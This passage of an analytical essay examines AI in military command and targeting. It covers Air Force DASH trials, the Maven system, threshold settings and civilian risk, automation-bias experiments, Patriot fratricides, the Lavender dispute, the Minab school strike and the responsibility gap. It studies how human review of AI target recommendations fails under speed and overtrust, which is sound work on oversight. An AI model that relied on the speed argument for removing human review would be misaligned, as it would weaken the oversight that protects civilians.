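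Others predict that senior commanders will instead use the same picture to run small engagements themselves. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a writer in the 1990s who expected mission command to die with "the last non-digital company command". Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that a commander will turn from a coach into a chess player. They extend the point to politicians. If a national leader can watch a squad live, the headquarters in between may seem unnecessary, and the leader may skip its staff's advice.

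*Data Defeat*, by Major Wayne Culbreth for the Modern War Institute, describes how this could happen in an American brigade. The brigade commander has a staff of 150 and large screens in a protected command post. The company commander, about seven kilometres away, has a tablet, a radio operator, a deputy busy with supplies and a first sergeant moving casualties. When the brigade staff can watch the company's drones and send messages straight to a platoon leader's device, they will be tempted to help. The company commander then has more messages to read and fewer decisions to make.

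Headquarters interfered with field commanders long before they had drones. In August 1915, hours after the Russian regimental commander Aleksandr Svechin had begun to withdraw, he received an order to hold his position, and then a reprimand for not obeying it. Roger McDermott retells the episode in Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*. A modern link would have delivered the order on time, but it would also have let the division send Svechin many more orders, based on a map that could not show how tired his soldiers were.

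The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 tested an early shared picture on a large scale. RAND researchers found that divisions and higher headquarters could see the battle well enough, but almost all front-line commanders complained that they could not. Near Baghdad, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone held a bridge with 1,000 soldiers and 30 tanks. He had been warned of one approaching Iraqi brigade, but three attacked. Headquarters in Qatar and Kuwait had so much sensor data that they sometimes had to stop accepting it. Higher headquarters had the best picture, as the pessimists would expect, but the links were too poor for anyone there to direct Marcone's battle, which he won without their direction.

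Russia's army shows how badly close control can fail. Its commanders micromanage their units with "directions, threats and cursing", according to intercepted transcripts that CEPA describes. The blogger Low (2026) recounts in *Russia's Top-Down Command Exacerbates Comms Loss, Ukraine Assault Gains* that when the troops lost access to Starlink and Telegram in February 2026, junior officers who needed permission to act had no direction. But the network did not create the habit of close control. Ukraine's army has DELTA, and the Kyiv Independent still reported repeated stories in 2024 of "suicidal" orders from above.

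Much therefore depends on who has permission to see and send what. Culbreth wants software to enforce the levels of control that the army's doctrine calls for, for instance by stopping a brigade from sending orders straight to a platoon. But a general who wants to intervene can usually have the permissions changed. Centralisation seems most likely in small wars, where links are good and a single strike can cause a political crisis. In a large war, no general could follow thousands of engagements a day. All of this is still mostly argument and anecdote. An exercise could test it quite cheaply by counting the orders that skip a level of command, with and without live video.

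### The DASH trials

There are more numbers on machine recommendations. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a military software team wrote prototype tools, and the Air Force compared battle managers' unaided results with results using the tools, or with the software's own proposals.

| Trial | Task | Time | Number of options | Quality |
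|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Find actions that are possible, permissible and desirable | A seventh of the time without tools | Three times as many valid ones | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, summer | Match weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | 10, against 3 | Accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September | Produce whole courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Not published | Best tool 97% viable, against 48% for people |

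The DASH 1 figures come from *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The teams worked through one scenario with their usual equipment and then similar ones with the new tools. Because the tools always came second, practice may explain some of the improvement, but practice alone probably wouldn't produce a sevenfold improvement.

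The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* claims that software in DASH 2 produced 30 times more options than people did. That is hard to reconcile with the figures Major General Robert Claude gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, which were 10 options from software and 3 from people. Claude also said that not all the options were viable. Some software, for example, had matched a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The official account adds that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is an encouraging sign of how fast such tools can improve, but it also means that a small fault had made at least a fifth of that tool's recommendations invalid.

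In DASH 3, military participants from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that evaluators considered 48% of the human plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of the best tool's plans.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everybody got about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the winning company had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text for its software beforehand. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

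The 97% is also the best score among seven teams. If all seven tools truly produced viable plans 90% of the time and evaluators judged 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 97% through luck. Even 90% would be far better than 48%, so the software's advantage on this task looks real, but smaller than the 97% suggests.

The published results cover plans on paper and do not include how they fared against an opponent. Organisers accounted for weather only by announcing its effects manually. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. It is also unknown whether a battle manager in a hurry would have spotted the 3% that were not viable, which matters if people are to remain the safeguard.

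In May 2026 the Air Force chained three software functions that identified objects, matched them with weapons or other means, and generated plans. One captain said the team now finished five or six tasks in the time one used to take. The service was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop reported the trial. Chaining makes accuracy more important. If three steps are each right 97% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right only 91% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial in which organisers changed the rules of engagement midway, but gives no accuracy figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which should be a much better test of judgement.

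### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with about 20 people using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The older cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

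Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one development exercise. The study is about how the Army built the system, and it does not define "performance" or give error rates for either cell. The 20 people did not face enemy fire or jamming. The comparison also leaves out the engineers at the companies, at least 21 of them, that supplied their software.

It is also unclear how hard the 2003 cell had to work. An American officer quoted in StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2003) was struck that an Air Force study found only 156 time-critical strikes in the whole campaign. If those were the cell's main output, it handled only a few a day, and a much smaller staff might have managed them even without AI. Maven probably still saves a lot of labour, since it automates much of what such a cell used to do by hand.

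In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to CSIS, Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about 42 an hour. Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds for each decision, if only one person looked at each target and nobody took a break. With 2,000 people, the same workload would leave two hours for each decision. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) expects staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time judging what it means. That will happen only if commanders don't use all the time saved to process more targets.

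### The argument from speed

Results like these support a popular argument that armies should delegate more to machines, because the faster side wins, human review is the slowest step in a strike, and armies can shorten that review without losing judgement. Lacey (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument in *Humanity's Last Order*, claiming that after 2030 any armed force that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose.

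Speed does decide some fights, since a ship under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond. But a bridge or an ammunition depot will still be there tomorrow, so deciding to attack it ten minutes sooner gains little. A quick decision can also be wrong, as when the Vincennes shot down the airliner.

Human review has often not been the slowest step. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such systems, 97% of analysts' time went on assembling data and 3% on analysing it. If a case took 100 minutes, software that assembled the data ten times faster would cut the total to 12.7 minutes. Removing the three minutes of human analysis as well would save far less. The Air Force divides planning into 13 steps, and DASH 3 covered one of them. If all 13 took equally long, making one instantaneous would shorten the process by less than 8%. As software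 speeds up the other steps, human review becomes more likely to be the slowest.

The central question is whether armies can shorten review without losing judgement. Better displays help, and a person can reject an obviously bad plan in seconds. But in DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need almost 17 hours to read one company's output. In practice, the software must discard most solutions first, so the reviewer judges only the software's shortlist. A reviewer in a hurry may also accept whatever is at the top.

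Even if all three premises were true, a general who is too slow could delegate to a captain instead of a machine, in line with the long-standing doctrine of mission command. If both sides drop human review, they both lose a chance to catch mistakes without gaining a lead over each other.

Lacey's argument depends on future AI that can match people at every cognitive task. Such AI would weaken the objection about judgement, because a slower and less capable human reviewer would seldom improve its plans. People would still have to specify the purpose of the fighting. Lacey accepts this and concludes that officers will need an even deeper understanding of war, because so much will depend on the intent they set before the fighting starts.

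### Commanding through settings

Much of that intent reaches the software as settings. A commander can limit where and when the software proposes targets, and which types it may propose. Priorities determine what comes first on the list, and a confidence threshold, like the sliding scale in Project Maven, hides the more doubtful objects. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff might tell planning software to stay 800 to 1,000 metres above mountain terrain, or to give more weight to capturing an objective and less to plans that endanger soldiers.

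Suppose a commander wants to destroy rocket launchers in a valley that civilians also use. The area is the valley, the only permitted target type is rocket launchers, and launchers within range of a nearby town take priority. In four hours the model gives 140 vehicles a score of at least 70%. Assume that the scores are accurate, so that 75% of the vehicles scoring between 70% and 80% are launchers, and that each civilian vehicle carries three people.

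| Threshold | Vehicles on the list | Launchers | Civilian vehicles | Civilians in them | Review time per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 6 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 80 | 72 | 8 | 24 | 3 minutes |
| 70% | 140 | 117 | 23 | 69 | 1 minute 43 seconds |

The last column assumes that one analyst checks every vehicle during the same four hours. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 70% roughly triples the number of launchers on the list, but it puts more than eleven times as many civilians at risk before the review. The longer list also leaves less time to check each vehicle. If the analyst catches two thirds of the civilian vehicles with six minutes for each, but only a third at the faster pace, the number of civilians still at risk after the review rises from about two to 46.

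The higher threshold, however, leaves 79 launchers off the list, and they may fire on the town. A commander could reasonably choose either setting, or might wait for another drone. But nobody can make that choice sensibly from a slider that shows only percentages. The screen should also show how many wrongly listed vehicles to expect and how much time there will be to check each vehicle on the list.

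Now suppose engineers install an overconfident new version of the model that gives a score of 95% to every vehicle that used to score between 70% and 80%. The threshold is still 90%, but 60 more vehicles pass it, including 15 civilian vehicles, and the number of civilians at risk rises from 6 to 51. A sensible rule would require engineers to test each new version on recent local images and the commander to reconfirm the threshold before the version goes live.

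Weights and priorities can distort a campaign too. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too heavily on quantities, citing the American "body count" in Vietnam. Software that ranks plans by the number of vehicles destroyed will favour places with many easy targets, even if the commander's purpose is to protect one bridge.

### Failed links and mismatched versions

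Settings are orders given in advance, so they can go out of date while a unit is out of contact. Suppose a headquarters closes part of the valley to attacks at noon because civilians are leaving through it. If the enemy began jamming a battery at 11:50, that battery still has the old map. One remedy is to give every permission an expiry time, after which the software stops proposing targets in that area until someone on the spot renews the permission. This protects civilians but gives the enemy a reason to jam. The local officer therefore needs the authority to renew the permission and an understanding of its purpose, which is the long-standing argument for mission command.

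Links seldom fail completely. In Ukraine, jamming is continuous but some part of the radio spectrum is always available, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Dynamic Support Relationships*. In Iraq in 2003, when the main network broke down, commanders sent basic orders as text messages through the vehicle-tracking system. A message marking a closed area or giving a model's version number takes very few bytes, so an army could give such messages priority over everything else.

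McDowell and colleagues present a more ambitious idea in a fictional account of an operation in which the enemy jams the communications of a major's unit. The major's planning software proposes new plans and estimates which of them other units' software is probably recommending too, so that the units can act together without talking. The idea has a precedent in Helmuth von Moltke's Prussian army, which trained its officers so alike that they could predict one another's decisions.

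This could fail if the units have different sensor data, as the fictional major realises about one distant battalion. Different model versions would cause the same problem. One battalion may have retrained its model in the field, and another may have missed the latest release. If each of five battalions independently has a 90% chance of seeing the expected plan at the top of its list, all five will see it only 59% of the time. The shared picture may also become inconsistent, with one headquarters marking a vehicle as a gun while its neighbour marks it as an excavator from the same image. An army can reduce these problems by freezing versions before an operation and labelling each track with the version that identified it, but freezing delays the use of anything the models learn during the operation.

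### Machine advice and Party control in China

China's army belongs to the Communist Party, and its units have Party committees and political officers alongside their commanders. This arrangement assumes that people with the right political authority make the important decisions. Chinese writers mostly reconcile it with machine advice by having software analyse and propose while people decide. This fits the CNA survey, in which the Chinese writers covered mostly kept humans in command.

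A strike system from the state arms company Norinco follows this division. In a recent exercise, it sent out drones, tracked targets, devised strike plans and distributed firing information. Almost everything except the command to fire was autonomous, according to a company video described in Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle*. The video is advertising, so it is weak evidence of how well the system works, but it shows that Norinco thought a Chinese military buyer would want to leave the command to fire to people.

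The Party can keep its authority this way while software takes over most of the planning and much of the supervision. But it has control only if a commander or committee has the time and knowledge to reject a plan. Another Chinese company, U-Tenet, offers a planning system called Tianji. Defense One describes it as a cloud-based "decision-making brain", which sounds like it does more than advise.

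The technology could appeal to China's centralised army because leaders in Beijing could watch distant units and set the same software limits for all of them. Defenders of mission command worry about it for the same reason. It could also make those leaders uneasy, because political officers cannot examine a model's parameters for loyalty. Defense One lists fitting AI into a centralised control structure and making it work reliably in complex situations among the army's unsolved problems.

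## What counts as human control over targeting by such a network

Norinco left the command to fire to a person, and Pentagon officials say the same is true of Maven. That person may have real control over a strike or almost none, depending on what they know about the target, how long they have to check it and whether anyone will listen if they refuse. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval might not be enough.

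### From "in the loop" to meaningful human control

A person in the loop must authorise each attack, while a person on the loop can only step in to stop one. Both terms describe where someone sits in the sequence, not whether they can catch a mistake. An officer who sees a box on a map labelled "rocket launcher, 93%", has 20 seconds to decide and presses "approve" is in the loop. But she would also have approved the attack in those 20 seconds if the model had put that label on a bus.

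The British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013, partly to rule out approval of this kind. Diplomats adopted the phrase in UN talks on autonomous weapons but have never agreed on a definition. The Pentagon's directive refers to human judgment instead.

The best-known philosophical account is Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. "System" here includes the people, databases and procedures as well as the software. One can test for tracking by asking whether the outcome would change if a fact changed. If soldiers move out of a barracks and a school moves in, a system that tracks the reasons for sparing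 schools will stop proposing the building as a target.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, and accepts that they may have to answer for its effects. A commander who knows that a model is "90% accurate" but not that engineers tested it in a different country doesn't understand it well enough.

The officer with 20 seconds fails the tracking condition, because her procedure would produce the same result for a bus as for a launcher. If nobody told her or her superiors how often the model confuses the two, the arrangement probably fails the tracing condition too. The conditions can be met even when nobody approves each shot. A ship's captain arguably has more control than the officer if the captain switches a defensive gun to automatic in an empty stretch of sea, knowing exactly what it will fire at, and switches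 it off when a friendly helicopter approaches.

One reasonable objection to this account is that it does not settle whose reasons count when a commander wants to destroy a launcher and a family next door wants to live, though the laws of war settle part of that. Another is that it does not say how reliably a system must respond. No weapon responds to every relevant fact, and an artillery crew usually can't see what it is shelling, so a very strict reading would rule out ordinary artillery. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the crew is only part of the system, and that an observer who watches the target and can call off the fire supplies what the crew lacks. The two conditions seem more useful for finding faults in an arrangement than for certifying that it is good enough.

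### Decisions made before the reviewer sees a target

Suppose an analyst has two minutes to approve or reject a strike on a warehouse that software has marked as a missile store. Other people have already made most of the decisions that will determine the analyst's choice.

The first is about data. Somebody decided how often to check database entries like the warehouse's, and if nobody has checked this one for nine years, the analyst may be reading about a previous owner. The model may also have learned from strike reports that nobody verified. A commander set the threshold at 70%, which made the list so long that the analyst has only two minutes for each building. The software sent its drones to a busier district, so the latest picture of the warehouse is three weeks old. Overnight, engineers installed an update that raised many buildings' scores.

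The analyst can still refuse the strike, but must decide using only the information these choices have left on the screen. Controlling the strike therefore requires controlling those choices too.

### How many errors the reviewers must catch

Suppose a network examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are legitimate targets. Its detector finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The reviewers receive 90 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the detector classified almost 99% of all objects correctly, because non-targets outnumber targets 99 to 1.

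| Review | Real targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| Reviewers catch 30% of the errors | 90 | 69 | 44% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of the errors | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Two independent reviewers each catch 80% | 90 | 4 | 4% |

The table assumes that reviewers never reject a real target. It omits the ten targets that the detector missed, because no reviewer sees them. The last row also assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both look up the building in the same outdated database, the second reviewer approves the same wrong targets as the first, and 20 wrong targets remain.

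How many errors people catch depends partly on how much time they have. Reports from the first 24 hours of the war with Iran give a figure of about 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. CSIS referred to targets that American forces hit, while The Decoder reports roughly 1,000 that Anthropic's Claude suggested, some of which reviewers may have rejected. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, a slower average of about one every four minutes.

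The 86 seconds is an average for the first day, so it does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Twenty teams working in parallel could have given each target almost half an hour, and planners may have studied many of the first day's targets long before the war. But much depends on careful review at this rate, because if 1% of 1,000 approved targets are wrong, there are ten wrong targets in one day.

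People can make target identification much more accurate if they examine the evidence themselves. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe current models.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may miss something because the machine did not flag it, or take a wrong action because the machine recommended it.

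Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested for both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They gave 80 students a simulated flying task, and half had a computer that announced when something needed attention. These students knew the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. They missed about 41% of the events that the computer failed to announce, while students who had only the gauges missed about 3%. When the computer recommended a wrong action, the students who had it took that action about 65% of the time.

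Professionals can also trust automated warnings too much. In a 1998 simulator study of 25 airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, although the other instruments looked normal.

In the experiment closest to targeting, *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants flew a simulated armed drone. They saw a quick series of photographs, each marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember whether an unmarked one was enemy or civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their minds before deciding whether to fire. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their choice about 58% of the time in a laboratory study of 135 people, and about 67% of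 the time in an online study of 423. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

Holbrook's participants recorded their own judgement before they saw the machine's, and still deferred to it. This is discouraging, because the same procedure is a popular remedy for reviewers' deference. But the participants were working from a fading memory of a picture, which gave them little reason to trust themselves. An analyst with a clear current image might defer much less.

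Other research suggests that automation bias varies widely. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. In medicine, a review by Goddard and colleagues (2012) found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, a serious effect but far from complete deference. Skitka's group found that people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to account for the accuracy of their decisions.

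None of these experiments measured the share of errors that trained military analysts catch when they work with real intelligence. Without that number, nobody can say which row of the table describes Maven.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system faced a version of this problem during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot classified what its radar detected using rules that engineers had written in advance, not learned models.

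On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed it was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. They checked for the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed, so they fired and killed both airmen.

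A person had approved the launch, but the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that much had gone wrong earlier. The engineers' criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft.

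Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge told the crew to ready the launchers but did not intend to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board wrote in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This made some sense for a heavy missile attack, when there might be no time for anything else. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare error was likely to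 kill somebody.

The computer on the Vincennes had the right altitude but the crew believed something else, whereas the Patriot crews believed a computer that was wrong. Telling people to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have helped in only one of these cases. All the crews needed a quick way to check what they believed against evidence from a separate source.

### The dispute over Lavender

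In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. The investigation cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the Gaza war the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had put its error rate at about 10%. One officer recalled spending around 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

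The Israeli military denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and said the military did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. According to the military, the database was not a list of people approved for attack, and analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the military's own rules.

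If the officers are right, the approvals did little to prevent mistakes. A 10 per cent error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking that the target is a man catches only cases where the software has marked a woman or a child, and misses every man mistaken for someone else. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours.

However, the 37,000 were people marked, not people attacked, and the 20 seconds was one officer's account of one step. Other staff still had to locate the person and estimate how many civilians the bomb would kill. The officers' firsthand accounts are valuable evidence, but outsiders cannot tell how typical their experience was. Israel has not published records of who opened which file and for how long, which would settle much of the dispute.

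### The school in Minab

The American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, is a harder and more informative case. It took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of a campaign in which Maven helped produce the target lists.

Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound less than 100 yards away, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), but a fence put up sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base. Just Security lists other changes visible by satellite, including three public entrances,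 a sports field painted on the asphalt and the removal of watchtowers. The school's walls were blue and pink, and it had had an online presence for years.

The UN mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* explains that this rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. The mission found no evidence of military use and judged the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) for the campaigning site Antiwar.com). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. Iran did not let the mission into the country, and its report, which also covered Iran's killing of protesters, drew on satellite images, video, experts and 73 witnesses (chair's statement in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026)). Such evidence is good for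 establishing what the building was and what hit it, but much weaker on what American officers saw on their screens.

The United States has not published an official account of the incident. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. By late October, the Pentagon had not announced when it would publish the inquiry.

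Nearly everything known about how the school became a target therefore comes from unnamed officials. Their accounts agree that the military's records were out of date. Central Command officers set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, The Decoder reports.

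Accounts differ on why nobody caught the error. Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen quotes two of the sources as saying the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, gives more weight to trust in the software. Kalinin (2026), summarising it for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, writes that some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, the school was among the sites Maven recommended for the first day. The command's team for reducing civilian harm, whose job was to look for such mistakes, had also shrunk from ten people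 to one, and nobody from it checked the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

Other officials defended the technology, telling The New York Times (2026) in March that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former military officials also blamed people rather than AI, in a Semafor report summarised by Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). In October, the retired general David Petraeus said that in his own assessment a human had made the final decision.

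Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, says the UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the American officials' account of an old database entry. The two could both be true if the intelligence seemed more believable because the database still listed the building as a naval facility.

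The most important unknown is how Maven produced its recommendation. A learned model may have misclassified an image of the building. Or the software may only have sorted and ranked entries that people had typed in years before, and an ordinary database program could have produced the same result. It is also not publicly known whether Claude handled the entry, whether the screen showed the entry's age, whether anyone opened a recent image, or how much time the final reviewer had.

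Old records have led to such strikes without any learned models. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such errors lacked the embassy's current address. One intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. The database error alone therefore does not show that AI caused the deaths in Minab. But producing target lists faster can make such errors more dangerous, because more old entries reach the strike stage and each gets less attention. Bloomberg found that Maven cut work on proposed lists from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes.

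Whatever part the software played, the Minab strike shows that an arrangement can keep a person in the loop and still fail on tracking. The reason to spare the building had existed for about a decade, and an American analyst had written it down, yet the strike went ahead as if the building were a barracks. The two anonymous accounts lead to different answers on tracing. In one, staff expected Maven to find stale records, so they did not understand what it could do. In the other, commanders read a warning and bypassed it, so they understood the danger and could be held responsible for the result. The accounts may describe different people, and only the unpublished inquiry could show how much each group contributed.

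### Software that looks for mistakes

The best argument for systems like Maven is that they could have prevented this strike. The fence, the entrances and the sports field were visible from above, and a program that compared every target's database entry with recent images and public websites might have flagged the contradiction. No staff could do this for thousands of sites in a few days.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The command has also added more public information and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

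An example with invented numbers shows why this is promising. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned targets have dangerously outdated records. A checking program catches 16 of them and wrongly flags about 5% of the other 980, which is 49. An analyst with 24 hours could then spend 22 minutes on each of the 65 flagged targets, instead of 86 seconds on each of the 1,000. A false alarm here takes up some of the analyst's time, whereas one from a program that proposes targets can get people killed.

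Four outdated targets would still get through, and automation bias makes them harder to find, because people who come to rely on the checker will probably look less carefully at the 935 targets it did not flag. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some Central Command staff believed Maven did this kind of checking before it did. Having people examine a random sample of unflagged targets from scratch would be a sensible precaution, and would also give an estimate of how many errors the checker misses. Neither Central Command nor Palantir has published such a figure.

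Mistakes found after a strike also have to reach the people planning the next one. The first two stages of the battle damage assessment at Minab were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen's sources, a third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. They said Central Command had also restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it. A US official, however, said the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system.

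Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. That is probably wise, since an automatic correction could mislabel a real base as a school as easily as a school as a base. But when the software flags a building, someone with access to the database still has to change the entry, and nobody did so after the analyst's note in 2019.

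## Who is responsible for harm when the system's behaviour was learned

Somebody typed the outdated record of the school in Minab and could have corrected it, but a learned model contains no such entry. Suppose that at 02:00 a brigade installs a new version of the classifier that picks out rocket launchers in its drone video. Engineers have retrained it on images from last week's strikes. At 06:00 it labels a lorry on a valley road as a launcher, with a score of 91%. An analyst agrees with the label, and the commander, who has two minutes to decide, approves a strike. The lorry is carrying irrigation pipes, and the strike kills five farm workers. The old version would have given the lorry 62%, below the brigade's threshold of 80%, so it would never have reached the commander.

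Nobody programmed the classifier to treat pipes as rocket tubes, and nobody knew it did until after the strike. Some philosophers argue that it is unfair to blame anyone in such cases, and they call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument from control and foresight

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
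2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal behaviour and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the manual.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control everything it does.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody is responsible.

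Candles illustrate the second premise. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. To illustrate the third, Matthias imagined a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designers must permit them. Matthias thought societies would keep using such machines anyway, because simpler ones could not do the work.

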